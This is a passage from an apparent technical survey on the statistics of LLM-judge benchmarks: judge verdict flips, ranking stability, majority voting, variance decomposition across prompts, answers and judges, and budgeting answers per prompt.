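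Gemini's rankings mostly stayed the same across the reruns. Every time, the same model came first and the same models made up the top three and top five. No model went from beating the baseline to losing to it. The rankings were stable because each model's win rate is an average over many prompts. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a disagreement rate of 4.94% means a variance of at most 0.0247 per verdict. Over 500 prompts, judge noise adds a standard error of at most √(0.0247/500), or 0.7 percentage points, if errors on different prompts are independent.

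The same averaging works for numerical scores. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for the German public sector that includes tasks with reference answers. It used GPT-4o mini to score 200 samples ten times on each of four measures, with the temperature at zero and the seed fixed. On a scale from 0 to 1, repeated scores of one sample had a typical standard deviation of about 0.05, but the 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide.

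Averaging can't keep a ranking stable when two models have nearly the same win rate. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 4 Maverick had a win rate of 39.6% and Llama 3.3 70B had 39.3%. By the calculation above, judge noise alone could add a standard error of up to 0.6 points to each figure, and Gemini reversed the models' order in four of the ten reruns.

The noisier judges changed their rankings more. On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5's top three models differed between the two runs in at least 51% of run pairs, and Sonnet 4.6's top five differed in 53%. Even Haiku, which almost never changed a verdict, changed its top five in at least 36% of run pairs, because two models were almost tied for fifth place. None of the four judges changed its first-place model between runs.

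Ayyagari also listed 15 expected orderings, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Gemini reproduced 12 of them in all ten reruns, but only 8 held in every rerun of every judge that tested them. Some failed because judges persistently disagreed with each other, which repeating the calls would not fix.

The choice of prompts also contributed more than judge noise to the uncertainty about neighbouring places in the ranking. On Arena-Hard with Gemini as judge, the ten models formed nine neighbouring pairs, and the data could not reliably separate six of them. Six pairs were still unresolved when the judge was assumed to be perfectly consistent and only the choice of prompts varied. When the prompts were fixed and only the judge varied, three pairs were unresolved.

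Ayyagari did nothing to prevent the platform from returning stored replies, so the flip rates are lower bounds. Caching may also explain part of Haiku's consistency, if its service stored more replies than the other models' services did. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning allowance the platform permits, and a larger one could have made it either more or less stable.

### Rerunning Arena-Hard's judge

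In October 2026, Yorke reran GPT-4.1 as the judge on the 500 hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, again at temperature zero (*Behind Aggregate Scores*, 2026). Every run used the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and for each order chose one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Yorke coded the verdicts from −2 to 2 and averaged the two orders. An average above zero counted as a win for GPT-4.1 mini, below zero as a loss, and exactly zero as a tie.

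Three identical runs gave GPT-4.1 mini overall scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but the verdict changed between win, loss and tie on an average of 21.2% of prompts from one run to another. Between the first two runs, 105 verdicts changed, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini, so the changes largely cancelled out in the overall score. Most changes were into or out of a tie, and the winner reversed on only 2.0% of prompts.

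Small changes in the average can still shift a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. Using Arena-Hard's scoring method and its published results for 27 other models, Yorke found that GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th in the three runs.

Yorke also tested other instructions for the judge. The disagreement rate was between 17.7% and 21.2% when the judge wrote out its reasoning first, and between 2.0% and 7.0% in four versions where it gave only the verdict label. But the simplest label-only version also raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%, and a judge that calls more ties may repeat its verdicts more often without being a better judge. This version also lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score by 4.1 points. It omitted several other instructions, such as the one to look for errors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

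### Why the figures differ

The pairwise results are easier to compare as disagreement rates, meaning how often two verdicts on the same question differ. For Yagubyan, applying 2f(1 − f) to each question gives about 18% for both judges, or slightly more if some verdicts split three ways. For Haldar and Hockenmaier, Qwen's three MT-Bench verdicts were not unanimous in 38.7% of cases. In each of those cases, at least two of the three pairs of verdicts disagree, so the disagreement rate is at least two-thirds of 38.7%, or about 26%.

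| Experiment | Temperature | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Haldar and Hockenmaier, Qwen3-32B on MT-Bench | 0.6 | at least 26% |
| Yorke, GPT-4.1 with reasoning first | 0 | 18–21% |
| Yagubyan, two small OpenAI judges | 1 | about 18% |
| Ayyagari, four judges on pairwise benchmarks | 0 | 0.13–9.7% |
| Yorke, GPT-4.1 with label only | 0 | 2–7% |

Much of the range probably comes from how close the answers are in quality. A judge that prefers one answer with probability 0.95 gives different verdicts in 9.5% of run pairs, while one that prefers it with probability 0.55 does so in 49.5%. At temperature zero, the rounding differences described earlier can still change a nearly tied verdict. Yorke used one of three runs to measure how strongly the judge preferred one answer, then counted changes between the other two. Where the first run had given a tie, 43.4% of outcomes changed. The rate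 fell to 33.8% at an average preference of half a point and 17.6% at one point, and was about 5% for stronger preferences. The experiment can't show whether the answers to the unstable prompts are about equally good or the judge handles those prompts badly.

Flips therefore matter most when the models are close. Yorke chose two models whose published comparison was near 50%, and Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality. Ayyagari mostly compared recent models with a 2023 version of GPT-4, which may have made the winner easier to see.

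Temperature had a clear effect in Yagubyan's experiment, but the hosted judges still changed verdicts at temperature zero. Yorke reports that Schroeder and Wood-Doughty found no variation at temperature zero when they ran open models on their own machines, which suggests that shared servers cause much of the remaining variation.

The choice of judge and the form of its output also affect how often the verdict changes, but the experiments rarely vary one without the other. In a pilot by Ayyagari, Haiku had a disagreement rate of 2.9% on 80 Arena-Hard prompts, more than twenty times its rate in the main experiment. In the pilot, Haiku compared two closely related Gemini models and gave its verdict in free text, while the main experiment used the older baseline and a fixed output format. Either difference could explain the higher rate.

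Some of the variation comes from the rules for combining verdicts. Each of Yorke's outcomes depends on two calls to the judge, so a change in either can alter the result. If the judge declares a tie with the answers in one order and slightly prefers one of them in the other order, the average is half a point, which counts as a win. Treating these cases as ties lowered the disagreement rate only from 21.2% to 19.3%, so this rule explains little of the difference from Ayyagari's results.

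### What repeated votes can fix

An evaluator can call the same judge several times and take the most common verdict. How much this helps depends on how strongly the judge favours one verdict. With two possible verdicts and independent calls, these are the chances that a majority vote gives the verdict the judge favours:

| Share of calls giving the favoured verdict | 1 vote | 3 votes | 11 votes |
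|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 92% |
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 63% |

Yagubyan estimated the same effect by drawing smaller sets of votes from the 50 trials. A single vote matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time, which is close to one minus the flip rate. Matching it 90% of the time took about 3 votes on average, and matching it 95% of the time took 11. On the 15 questions with flip rates of 10% or more, reaching 90% took 15 votes, and even 50 votes did not reach 95%. An evaluator could therefore start with a few votes on every prompt and add more only where the verdicts are split.

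A more repeatable verdict can also be more accurate. On SummaC, where human labels serve as the answer key, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that taking the majority of three votes raised accuracy from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen and from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek. They also report that switching off sampling made the judges less accurate, but this evidence is weak because the drops were only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, about the same as the variation between single runs or smaller.

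In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested repeated votes against human labels on yes/no checks of research reports and coding sessions. Most of the improvement came within three to five votes. Further votes added little, since they cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

A majority vote also discards information about how close the verdicts were. In the ten verdicts on the neighbour's note, A won seven times and tied once, so its average score is 0.75 if a tie counts as half, but a majority vote gives it 1. That may be acceptable for a preference label, but a benchmark meant to estimate the expected score should average the verdicts instead.

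Either method gives a more precise score only for the answers the judge scored. Even if a judge prefers the same friendly note to the neighbour in all 50 trials, the model's next note could still lose. Ayyagari's ten models each wrote one answer per prompt, Yagubyan used one pair of answers per question, and Yorke reused existing answers, as did Haldar and Hockenmaier, so none of these experiments measures answer variance.

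## How much of the variation comes from the answers and how much from the judge?

Scoring the same answers repeatedly measures only the judge's noise. To measure the variance from the answers as well, researchers must also have the model write new answers, and only a few studies have repeated both steps. In most of those studies, the score changed more when the model wrote a new answer than when the same judge scored the old answer again. Using a different model as the judge can change the score more than either.

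### Splitting the variance on one prompt

Take one prompt, and let y be the answer the model happens to write and s the score it receives. The law of total variance splits the variance of s into two parts:

Var(s) = Var[ E(s | y) ] + E[ Var(s | y) ]

E(s | y) is the average score that answer y would get from unlimited calls to the judge. The first term, the answer variance, is the variance of these averages across answers. Var(s | y) is the variance of repeated scores of the same answer, and its average over answers is the judge noise.

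The total variance of the scores is exactly the variance from the answers plus the variance from the judge. A score s differs from the expected score μ by the sum of E(s | y) − μ, which depends only on the answer y, and s − E(s | y), which depends on the judge call. Squaring this sum gives the squares of the two terms plus twice their product. For any given answer, the second term averages zero, so the product does too.

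In the earlier four-prompt table, three poems about a closed factory scored 7, 3 and 5. Suppose the evaluator has the judge score each poem twice more. The two outcomes below are invented, and each list starts with the original score.

| Poem | Scores, case 1 | Mean | Scores, case 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7, 8, 6 | 7 | 7, 3, 5 | 5 |
| Second | 3, 2, 4 | 3 | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |
| Third | 5, 6, 4 | 5 | 5, 7, 3 | 5 |

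In case 1, the judge noise (the variance of repeated scores of the same poem) is 1, and the variance of the three means is 4. A mean of three calls still contains a third of the judge noise, so the estimated answer variance is 4 − 1/3, or 3.67. In case 2, the judge noise is 4 and the means are identical, so the same subtraction gives 0 − 4/3, or −1.33. A true variance can't be negative, so analysts usually report such an estimate as zero. This means that the poems' mean scores differed no more than judge noise alone would make them differ, but it doesn't show that the poems are equally good.

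The original three scores fit both cases equally well. A benchmark that collects one answer per prompt and judges it once has the same problem on a larger scale. The variance of its scores across prompts is the sum of the prompt variance, the average answer variance and the average judge noise, and no calculation can recover the parts from the total. The total is enough to calculate a standard error if the prompts represent a larger population, but it doesn't show whether to collect more answers or make more judge calls. It also can't reveal a judge bias that applies equally to every answer, because a judge that gives every answer one point too many raises all the scores without changing their variance.

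### A design that separates the sources

To separate all the sources of variation, an evaluator collects several answers per prompt and has each of several judges score every answer more than once. Statisticians call this a crossed design because every judge scores every answer. The answers are nested within prompts because each answer belongs to only one prompt.

| What the evaluator repeats | What the repetition identifies |
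|---|---|
| Prompts | Prompt variance |
| Answers to the same prompt | Answer variance |
| Judges on the same answer | Differences in leniency, and disagreements about particular prompts or answers |
| Calls to the same judge on the same answer | Judge noise |

The disagreements in the third row are called interactions. A judge that scores poems higher and travel plans lower than the other judges do has a prompt-by-judge interaction. If it also scores one particular poem lower than they do, that is an answer-by-judge interaction. With only one call per judge, a low score for that poem could reflect either this interaction or chance. Anand called each judge three times because the noise floor cannot be computed from single calls.

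With 80 prompts, ten answers per prompt, five judges and three calls per judge for each answer, the full design takes 12,000 judge calls per tested model. Most studies leave out one kind of repetition, so they can't separate the variance component it would have identified from another.

### The variance of a benchmark average

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, used a crossed design with one call per judge and answer. They model each score of a tested model as a sum:

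Xᵢⱼₗ = μ + αᵢ + βᵢⱼ + γₗ + εᵢⱼₗ

Here μ is the average score that the whole panel of judges would give if there were no noise. The prompt effect αᵢ is positive if the model scores well on prompt i, and the answer effect βᵢⱼ is positive if answer j is better than the model's usual answer to that prompt. The judge effect γₗ is judge l's leniency compared with the panel average, so the γ values of the whole panel add up to zero. Everything else goes into the residual εᵢⱼₗ. μ includes any bias that all the judges share.

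The benchmark score is the average over n prompts, m answers per prompt and K judges. The n independent prompt effects contribute σα²/n to its variance, the nm answer effects contribute σβ²/(nm), and the nmK residuals contribute σε²/(nmK).

The judge effect behaves differently because the same γₗ is in every score that judge l gives. More prompts and answers repeat it without averaging it away. To include it, Zhu and colleagues apply the law of total variance again, this time conditioning on which K judges the evaluator drew from a panel of P. For any particular set of judges the average γ is a constant, which leaves the three terms above. Between sets, the average γ varies, which adds a fourth:

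Var(X̄) = σα²/n + σβ²/(nm) + σε²/(nmK) + (σγ²/K) × (P − K)/(P − 1)

The last fraction corrects for drawing judges without replacement. It is 1 for a single judge and 0 for the full panel, whose effects cancel. (Zhu and colleagues use this property to rotate judges across answers instead of having every judge score everything.)

### Five models on MT-Bench

Zhu and colleagues had five models write ten answers to each of the 80 MT-Bench questions. The same five models then scored every answer from 1 to 10, so each model's answers received 4,000 scores.

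| Variance component | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.530 | 0.882 | 0.634 | 0.408 | 0.393 |
| Answer | 0.266 | 0.238 | 0.076 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Judge leniency | 0.947 | 0.503 | 0.339 | 0.435 | 0.427 |
| Residual | 1.486 | 1.130 | 0.564 | 0.661 | 0.830 |

Suppose an evaluator tests Qwen with one answer per question and one judge drawn at random from the five. The prompt term is 1.530/80, or 0.0191, the answer term is 0.0033, and the residual term is 0.0186. These add up to a variance of 0.041, which gives a standard error of 0.20 points. The judge term is not divided by 80, so it stays at 0.947. Adding it raises the variance to 0.988 and the standard error to 0.99 points, so the choice of judge accounts for 96% of the variance.

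That figure comes from differences in the judges' average scores. Qwen's answers averaged 5.99 when Claude judged them, 6.09 with GPT, 7.16 with Gemini, 8.02 with Qwen itself and 8.39 with Llama. An evaluator who reruns the test with the same judge won't see this variance, because the judge's leniency doesn't change between runs.

On MT-Bench, the gap between models depended on the judge. Gemini 3 Flash beat Qwen by 2.72 points when Gemini was the judge and by 2.11 when GPT was, but the two tied when Qwen was. The judges were therefore not equally lenient to every model, since equal leniency would shift all the scores together and leave the gaps unchanged.

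The residual is four to eight times as large as the answer variance for Qwen, Llama and GPT, but much of it may not be judge noise. Each judge scored each answer only once, so the residual also contains both interactions. When Yagubyan's judges scored the same answer repeatedly at temperature 1, their scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, or a variance of about 0.36. Zhu and colleagues' judges ran at temperature zero on MT-Bench. If their noise variance was no greater than 0.36, it made up at most a quarter of Qwen's residual. This is only a rough guide because the two studies used different judge models.

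The interactions also make the estimates of answer variance too low. Zhu and colleagues measure how much the five-judge averages differ between answers to the same prompt, then subtract a fifth of the residual variance, as the poem example subtracted a third of the judge noise. If a judge is harsh on one prompt, it lowers the scores of all ten answers equally, which adds nothing to the differences between them. But the residual variance includes the variance this harshness causes, so the subtraction wrongly removes a fifth of that variance from the estimate of answer variance.

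The table limits how large the error can be, but doesn't give its actual size. If the entire residual came from prompt-by-judge interactions, the answer variance for Qwen would be 0.266 + 1.486/5, or 0.56. Ignoring ordinary estimation error, the corresponding upper limits are 0.46 for Llama, 0.19 for GPT, 0.13 for Gemini and 0.17 for Claude. So the zeros for Gemini and Claude, which replace negative estimates, don't show that all their answers to a prompt were equally good. Qwen and Llama still had more answer variance than the three newer models, because even their lowest values exceed the others' upper limits.

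### Ten-turn therapy sessions

Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on MindEval, where the model plays a therapist in 50 scenarios with a simulated patient. They collected five sessions of ten turns for each scenario, and each session was scored as one answer, from 1 to 5 on qualities such as empathy and safety. Judge leniency was the largest variance component for four of the five models, at between 0.15 and 0.52. For the fifth, GPT, the residual was larger, at 0.207 against 0.132 for judge leniency. On MT-Bench, either the prompt variance or the residual was larger than judge leniency for every model.

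MindEval's scores span four points and MT-Bench's span nine, so a fair comparison of their variances requires multiplying MindEval's by (9/4)², or about 5.1. Without this adjustment, the answer variances on MindEval look much smaller than on MT-Bench, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that random choices average out over a session's many turns.

| Tested model | MT-Bench | MindEval | MindEval, rescaled |
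|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.266 | 0.100 | 0.506 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.238 | 0.019 | 0.096 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.238 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

After rescaling, the estimated answer variance was lower in the therapy sessions than on MT-Bench for Llama, but higher for the other four. These data therefore give little support to the idea that longer conversations make scores more stable. Interactions make both sets of estimates too low, possibly by different amounts, so the small differences for Gemini and Claude may not be real.

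The prompts mattered less on MindEval than on MT-Bench, because every MindEval scenario tests the same skills with a different patient, while MT-Bench questions range from mathematics to roleplay. For four of the five models on MindEval, the answer variance was larger than the prompt variance. On a benchmark like this, variation between repeated answers makes up a larger share of the total uncertainty than it does on MT-Bench.

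### Running the model again or judging again

*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) compared the two sources of variation by collecting repeated answers from three models and repeating the judging with a fixed panel of three judges. New answers produced 1.6 times as much variance as repeated judging for Claude, 2.0 times as much for Gemini and 3.1 times as much for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The paper therefore recommends prioritizing more answers over repeated judging.

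That advice may not carry over to a single judge. Averaging three judges with independent noise divides the judging variance by three. If the reported figure is for such an average, one judge would have three times that judging variance, and the ratios would fall to about 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. New answers would then add no more variance than new judging. According to the paper, the ratio probably depends on how many judges are on the panel and how detailed the rubric is.

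*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by running commands and reading the results. The agents did machine learning research for up to ten hours per run. The benchmark uses no reference answer or outcome score. A judge model reads the log of the run, extracts quotations and answers narrow questions about them. A majority of three votes decides each question, and a program then turns the results into scores between 0 and 1.

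The table shows the average difference between two scores when the judge read the same log twice, when the same agent did the same task twice, and when different agents did the task. The last column uses those averages to estimate roughly how much of the variance between two runs by the same agent comes from the judge. A second run changes the score through both the agent's new work and the new judging, and for roughly bell-shaped differences the variance is proportional to the square of the average difference. For the evidence score, the judge's share is (0.04/0.12)², or 11%.

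| What the score measures | Same log judged twice | Same agent run twice | Different agents | Share of run-to-run variance from judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence: whether claims rest on observed results | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 11% |
| Experiment: whether the agent learned from its tests | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 13% |
| Revision: whether it dealt with contradicted ideas | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 48% |
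| Whether it avoided cheating | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 41% |

For the first two scores, nearly all the variation came from the agent's work. Judging contributed more to the other two, probably because of how the benchmark computes them. Few research ideas in a log are clearly contradicted, so a single changed verdict can change the revision score a lot. The cheating score is 1 if the judge finds no instance and 0.5 if it finds one. The revision figures also come from only 10 to 13 pairs of scores per column, compared with at least 33 for the others.

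Evidence scores differed almost as much between two runs of one agent (0.12) as between runs of different agents (0.15). With only one run per agent, we could therefore learn little about which agent handles evidence better.

When GPT-5.6 replaced GLM-5.3 as the judge and rescored 12 logs from chip-design tasks, the evidence scores changed by 0.16 on average and the cheating scores did not change. The logs came from a different benchmark, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

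### Where an agent's score changes

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) traced run-to-run variation to particular parts of a score. Its benchmark gives coding agents 16 scenarios, each with two simulated users, one relaxed and one mildly frustrated and sometimes rude. The overall score is the average of six measures on a scale from 0 to 100. A judge model scores five of them, such as how well the agent followed instructions. The sixth is the share of runs that pass automatic checks, such as software tests. These checks rely on known requirements, but they are useful here because their results can change only if the agent's work changes.

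Five runs of one agent built on GLM-5.1 had an average score of 67.28 with a standard deviation of 0.94. The automatic checks accounted for 60.5% of the variance, the judge's scores for avoidable mistakes for 18.1%, and its scores for the end result for 16.2%. The judge scored new work each time, so its two shares include changes in the agent's work as well as judge noise. At least 60% of the variance therefore came from outside the judge.

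Of the 32 combinations of scenario and user, the agent passed 15 in all five runs and failed one in all five. The other 16 changed from run to run. If they changed independently, their pass rates imply a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points in the overall pass rate. That rate makes up a sixth of the overall score, so the score would move by about one point, close to the variation Podivilov and colleagues observed. They chose a mid-range model because it would expose this instability. A model that nearly always passes should vary less.

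The simulated user is also a language model, and may say different things in each run. In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) simulated phone calls to voice agents. In a check on four systems, they had to discard and repeat 12% of the conversations because the simulated caller made errors, nearly always by straying from its assigned goal. They did this before computing any scores, so that the caller's mistakes would not count as variation in the agent.

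Two published analyses attribute much of the variance in scores to the judge, but both used fixed answers, so neither included any variance from asking the model again. Yagubyan attributes 44.7% of the variance in pointwise scores to judge noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analysed ratings from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and attributes 43.8% of their variance to differences between judges and another 16.7% to judges disagreeing about particular items.

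A source's percentage of the variance also depends on how much variance the other sources add, so Yagubyan's closely matched answers make the judge's share larger. Reporting the variance in points, as Zhu and colleagues do, avoids this problem as long as the scales match.

### What makes answers vary more

A model's answers can differ in more ways when the prompt leaves more choices open. In their plastic-bottle experiment, Haase and colleagues divided the variance among the choice of model, the wording of the prompt, the combination of the two, and repeated answers to the same prompt. In the table below, the combination's share for the number of ideas is what remains after subtracting the other three shares.

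| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Wording of the prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Combination of model and wording | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Repeated answers | 10.56% | 33.70% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the last row are 9.96% to 10.94% and 29.29% to 38.53%. A program counted the ideas, so the 33.70% contains no judge noise, though it may partly reflect changes the providers made to their services during the experiment.

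None of the prompts said how many ideas to give, and models often gave a different number each time. Originality was steadier, partly because each answer's score was the average over all its ideas, about 48 in a typical answer, so a few unusually good or bad ideas had little effect. When a judge gives a whole answer one mark, there is no such averaging to limit the effect of those ideas.

Tighter instructions can reduce the variety of answers. Haase and colleagues banned titles and colons in one version of their prompt, and the models produced more than 100 exact duplicates of common ideas, such as building a miniature greenhouse. The share of unique ideas fell by 5.9 percentage points compared with the basic prompt, although the researchers had intended the ban to change only the format.

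It is less clear how a model's ability affects its answer variance. Zhu and colleagues conclude from their MT-Bench results that stronger models produce more deterministic outputs, and they expect further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to reduce the variance more. But the upper limit of the scoring scale could produce the same pattern. When Gemini judged its own answers, it gave them an average of 9.88 out of 10, which leaves almost no room for scores to vary even if the answers are very different.

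Other results don't support a simple link between how strong a model is and how uniform its answers are. Haase and colleagues report that 99.5% of the ideas from GPT-5.1 were unique, while the smaller Gemma 3 27B repeated certain phrases in 64% of its outputs. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, GPT-5.5 Thinking had the highest answer variance of the three models.

On pass/fail tasks, a better model's results could vary either more or less. If a model passes with probability p, the variance of its result is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at p = 0.1, 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 again at p = 0.9. A stronger model will therefore be more consistent on tasks it has mastered, but it may become less consistent on tasks it used to fail every time.

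Scores for long agent runs can also vary a little or a lot, depending on what the evaluator scores. If the score is an average over many separate steps, good and bad luck partly cancel. If it depends on whether the finished program works, one early mistake can decide the result, as the coding agent's 16 unstable combinations suggest. Two runs may share most of their steps, yet one may pass and the other fail.

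## How many answers should be sampled for each prompt?

Extra answers to the same prompts make a benchmark score more precise, but only up to a limit set by how much the prompts differ. If new prompts are free, an evaluator who wants to know how a model handles a certain kind of request should collect one answer per prompt and spend the rest of the budget on more prompts. Several answers per prompt make sense when prompts are expensive, when the set of prompts is fixed, or when the score on a particular prompt matters.

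### What averaging can reduce

Suppose a model answers each of n prompts K times. (In Zhu and colleagues' formula K counted judges, but here it counts answers, as in Miller's paper.) Write the score of answer j to prompt i as xᵢ + εᵢⱼ, where xᵢ is the expected score for the prompt and εᵢⱼ is the chance deviation of that answer. The deviations average zero and have variance σᵢ². The sum of K independent deviations has variance Kσᵢ², and dividing the sum by K divides its variance by K², so the average deviation has variance σᵢ²/K. Averaging doesn't change xᵢ, because all K answers share it. For the average over n independently drawn prompts, Miller therefore gets

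Var(score) = ( Var(x) + E[σᵢ²] / K ) / n

Var(x) is the prompt variance and E[σᵢ²] is the average variance within prompts. Sampling more prompts reduces both terms, while sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the second.

In Miller's earlier true/false example, Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σᵢ²] is 1/6.

| Answers per prompt | Variance per prompt | Reduction | Standard error on 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
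| 1 | 1/4 | none | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 4.1 points |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3.5 points |
| 6 | 1/9 | 5/9 | 3.3 points |
| Unlimited | 1/12 | 2/3 | 2.9 points |

In this example, sampling more answers per prompt can reduce the variance by at most two-thirds. Sampling four answers per prompt halves it and takes 400 answers, while doubling the number of prompts, with one answer each, halves it with only 200. Miller advises raising K until E[σᵢ²]/K is much smaller than Var(x), since further answers then have little effect. Here, K would have to be well above 2.

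### The same calculation with a judge

If each answer gets its own judge call, averaging K answers per prompt divides both the answer variance and the judge's noise variance by K. For Llama 3.3 70B on MT-Bench, Zhu and colleagues estimated a prompt variance of 0.882, an answer variance of 0.238 and a residual variance of 1.130. Suppose a single judge, typical of their five, scores every answer, so that differences in leniency between judges add no variance. If the residual is all noise, one answer to each of the 80 questions gives a standard error of √((0.882 + 0.238 + 1.130)/80), or 0.168 points.

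| Design | Answers | Judge calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 prompts, one answer each | 80 | 80 | 0.168 |
| 80 prompts, one answer each, judged five times | 80 | 400 | 0.130 |
| 80 prompts, five answers each | 400 | 400 | 0.120 |
| 160 prompts, one answer each | 160 | 160 | 0.119 |
| 80 prompts, unlimited answers | unlimited | unlimited | 0.105 |

Doubling the number of prompts, with one answer each, gives about the same precision as sampling five answers to each of the original prompts, and it takes only 40% as many answers. Zhu and colleagues prove that when the total number of answers is fixed and each gets one judge call, the variance rises steadily with K, the number of answers per prompt. It is therefore best to sample one answer per prompt until the prompts run out, and only then to sample more answers to each.

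The five-answer standard error of 0.120 is too low if part of the residual is a lasting prompt-by-judge effect, which averaging answers can't reduce. If the entire residual came from such effects, the answer variance would be 0.46, as calculated earlier, and averaging would shrink only that part of the total variance of 2.25. The standard error with five answers would be √((1.79 + 0.46/5)/80), or 0.153, while 160 prompts with one answer each would still give 0.119. Zhu and colleagues' data could be used to estimate this effect, but their analysis left it in the residual.

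Judging one answer five times is less effective than judging five answers once each, because it doesn't reduce the variance between answers. It makes sense mainly when producing an answer takes far more time or compute than judging it, as with an agent that works for hours. Repeated judge calls can also be divided unevenly among answers. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) describes a method that estimates how much each answer's score varies as the results come in, and gives more calls to the answers with the most variable scores. On two datasets, this reduced the largest error in any answer's estimated score.

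That method improves individual scores but not necessarily the benchmark average. Suppose an evaluator can make ten judge calls to score two answers, and the variance of a single call is 0.1 for the first answer and 0.9 for the second. With five calls each, the scores have variances of 0.02 and 0.18. With one call for the first answer and nine for the second, both variances are 0.1, so the less precise score improves. The variances add up to 0.2 in both cases, so the average of the two scores is no more precise.

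Evaluators can sometimes remove sampling noise without extra calls. If the model answers with a single token, Miller recommends using the probability of the correct token as the score instead of sampling an answer. This does not work for a long letter or poem, which has no single correct token, but evaluators can apply the same method to a judge's one-word verdict. AlpacaEval 2 uses the judge's preference probability as the score, which removes the noise from sampling the verdict but not the variance from sampling the answer.

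### When a new prompt costs more than a new answer

A good prompt may need an expert to write it, a second person to check it and a rubric for the judge. Let cₚ be the cost of preparing a prompt and cₐ the cost of generating and judging one answer. A budget B then pays for n = B/(cₚ + Kcₐ) prompts with K answers each. Writing σ_b² for the variance between prompts and σ_w² for the variance within them, and substituting n into Miller's formula, gives

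Var(score) = (σ_b² + σ_w²/K)(cₚ + Kcₐ) / B

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, two of which depend on K. The term Kσ_b²cₐ grows with K, because money spent on answers can't buy prompts. The term σ_w²cₚ/K shrinks. Their product is the same for every K, so their sum is smallest when they are equal:

K* = √( (cₚ/cₐ) × (σ_w²/σ_b²) )

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula. The best number of answers grows with the square root of the prompt's cost, so it doubles when the prompt costs four times as much.

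Suppose a prompt costs 20 times as much as an answer. For Llama on MT-Bench, the variance within prompts is 0.238 + 1.130 = 1.368, which is 1.55 times the prompt variance, so K* = √(20 × 1.55) ≈ 5.6. The table compares designs that each cost about as much as 2,100 answers, with the number of prompts rounded down.

| Answers per prompt | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.150 |
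| 2 | 95 | 0.128 |
| 3 | 91 | 0.121 |
| 5 | 84 | 0.117 |
| 10 | 70 | 0.121 |
| 20 | 52 | 0.135 |

Sampling three to ten answers per prompt comes within about 4% of the best result, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the exact costs or variances. If the residual consists entirely of lasting prompt-by-judge effects, K* falls to 2.3, and even the best design has a standard error of 0.146, hardly better than the 0.150 from one answer per prompt. Three answers per prompt would be close to the best choice in both cases.

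### What experiments with repeated answers have found

Published tests of repeated sampling mostly use benchmarks with answer keys or automatic checks. They show how the statistics work, but the variances they report may not apply to writing scored by a judge.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much repeated sampling can reduce variance on 99 programming problems. Sixteen models wrote five programs per problem under each of two sets of instructions, and LeetCode's automatic tests marked them. Even unlimited repetition can divide the variance by at most 1 + σ_w²/σ_b². For the median model, this limit was 1.34, which would narrow confidence intervals by 14%. The highest limit was 1.71, which would narrow them by 23%. On average, the models passed all five times or failed all five times on about 80% of the problems, which left little variation to average away.

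The ceiling is 3 in Miller's true/false example. For Llama's judged scores, it is 2.55 if the residual is all noise and 1.26 if it is all lasting. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 and expect higher ceilings at higher temperatures and on benchmarks with more medium-difficulty problems.

Sampling two answers per problem is better than sampling one only when a problem costs more than about seven times as much as an answer. They calculate that K* reaches 1 at a ratio of about 3.5, but the number of answers has to be whole. They think the main reason to repeat answers on this benchmark is to measure the two variances, which single answers can't separate, and they recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem.

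Treating all the repeated answers as independent gave intervals that were about half as wide as they should have been for performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for performance on the same 99 problems. For new problems, Zhou and colleagues resample whole problems, keeping the answers to each one together. Miller calculates the standard error from the prompt averages for the same purpose.

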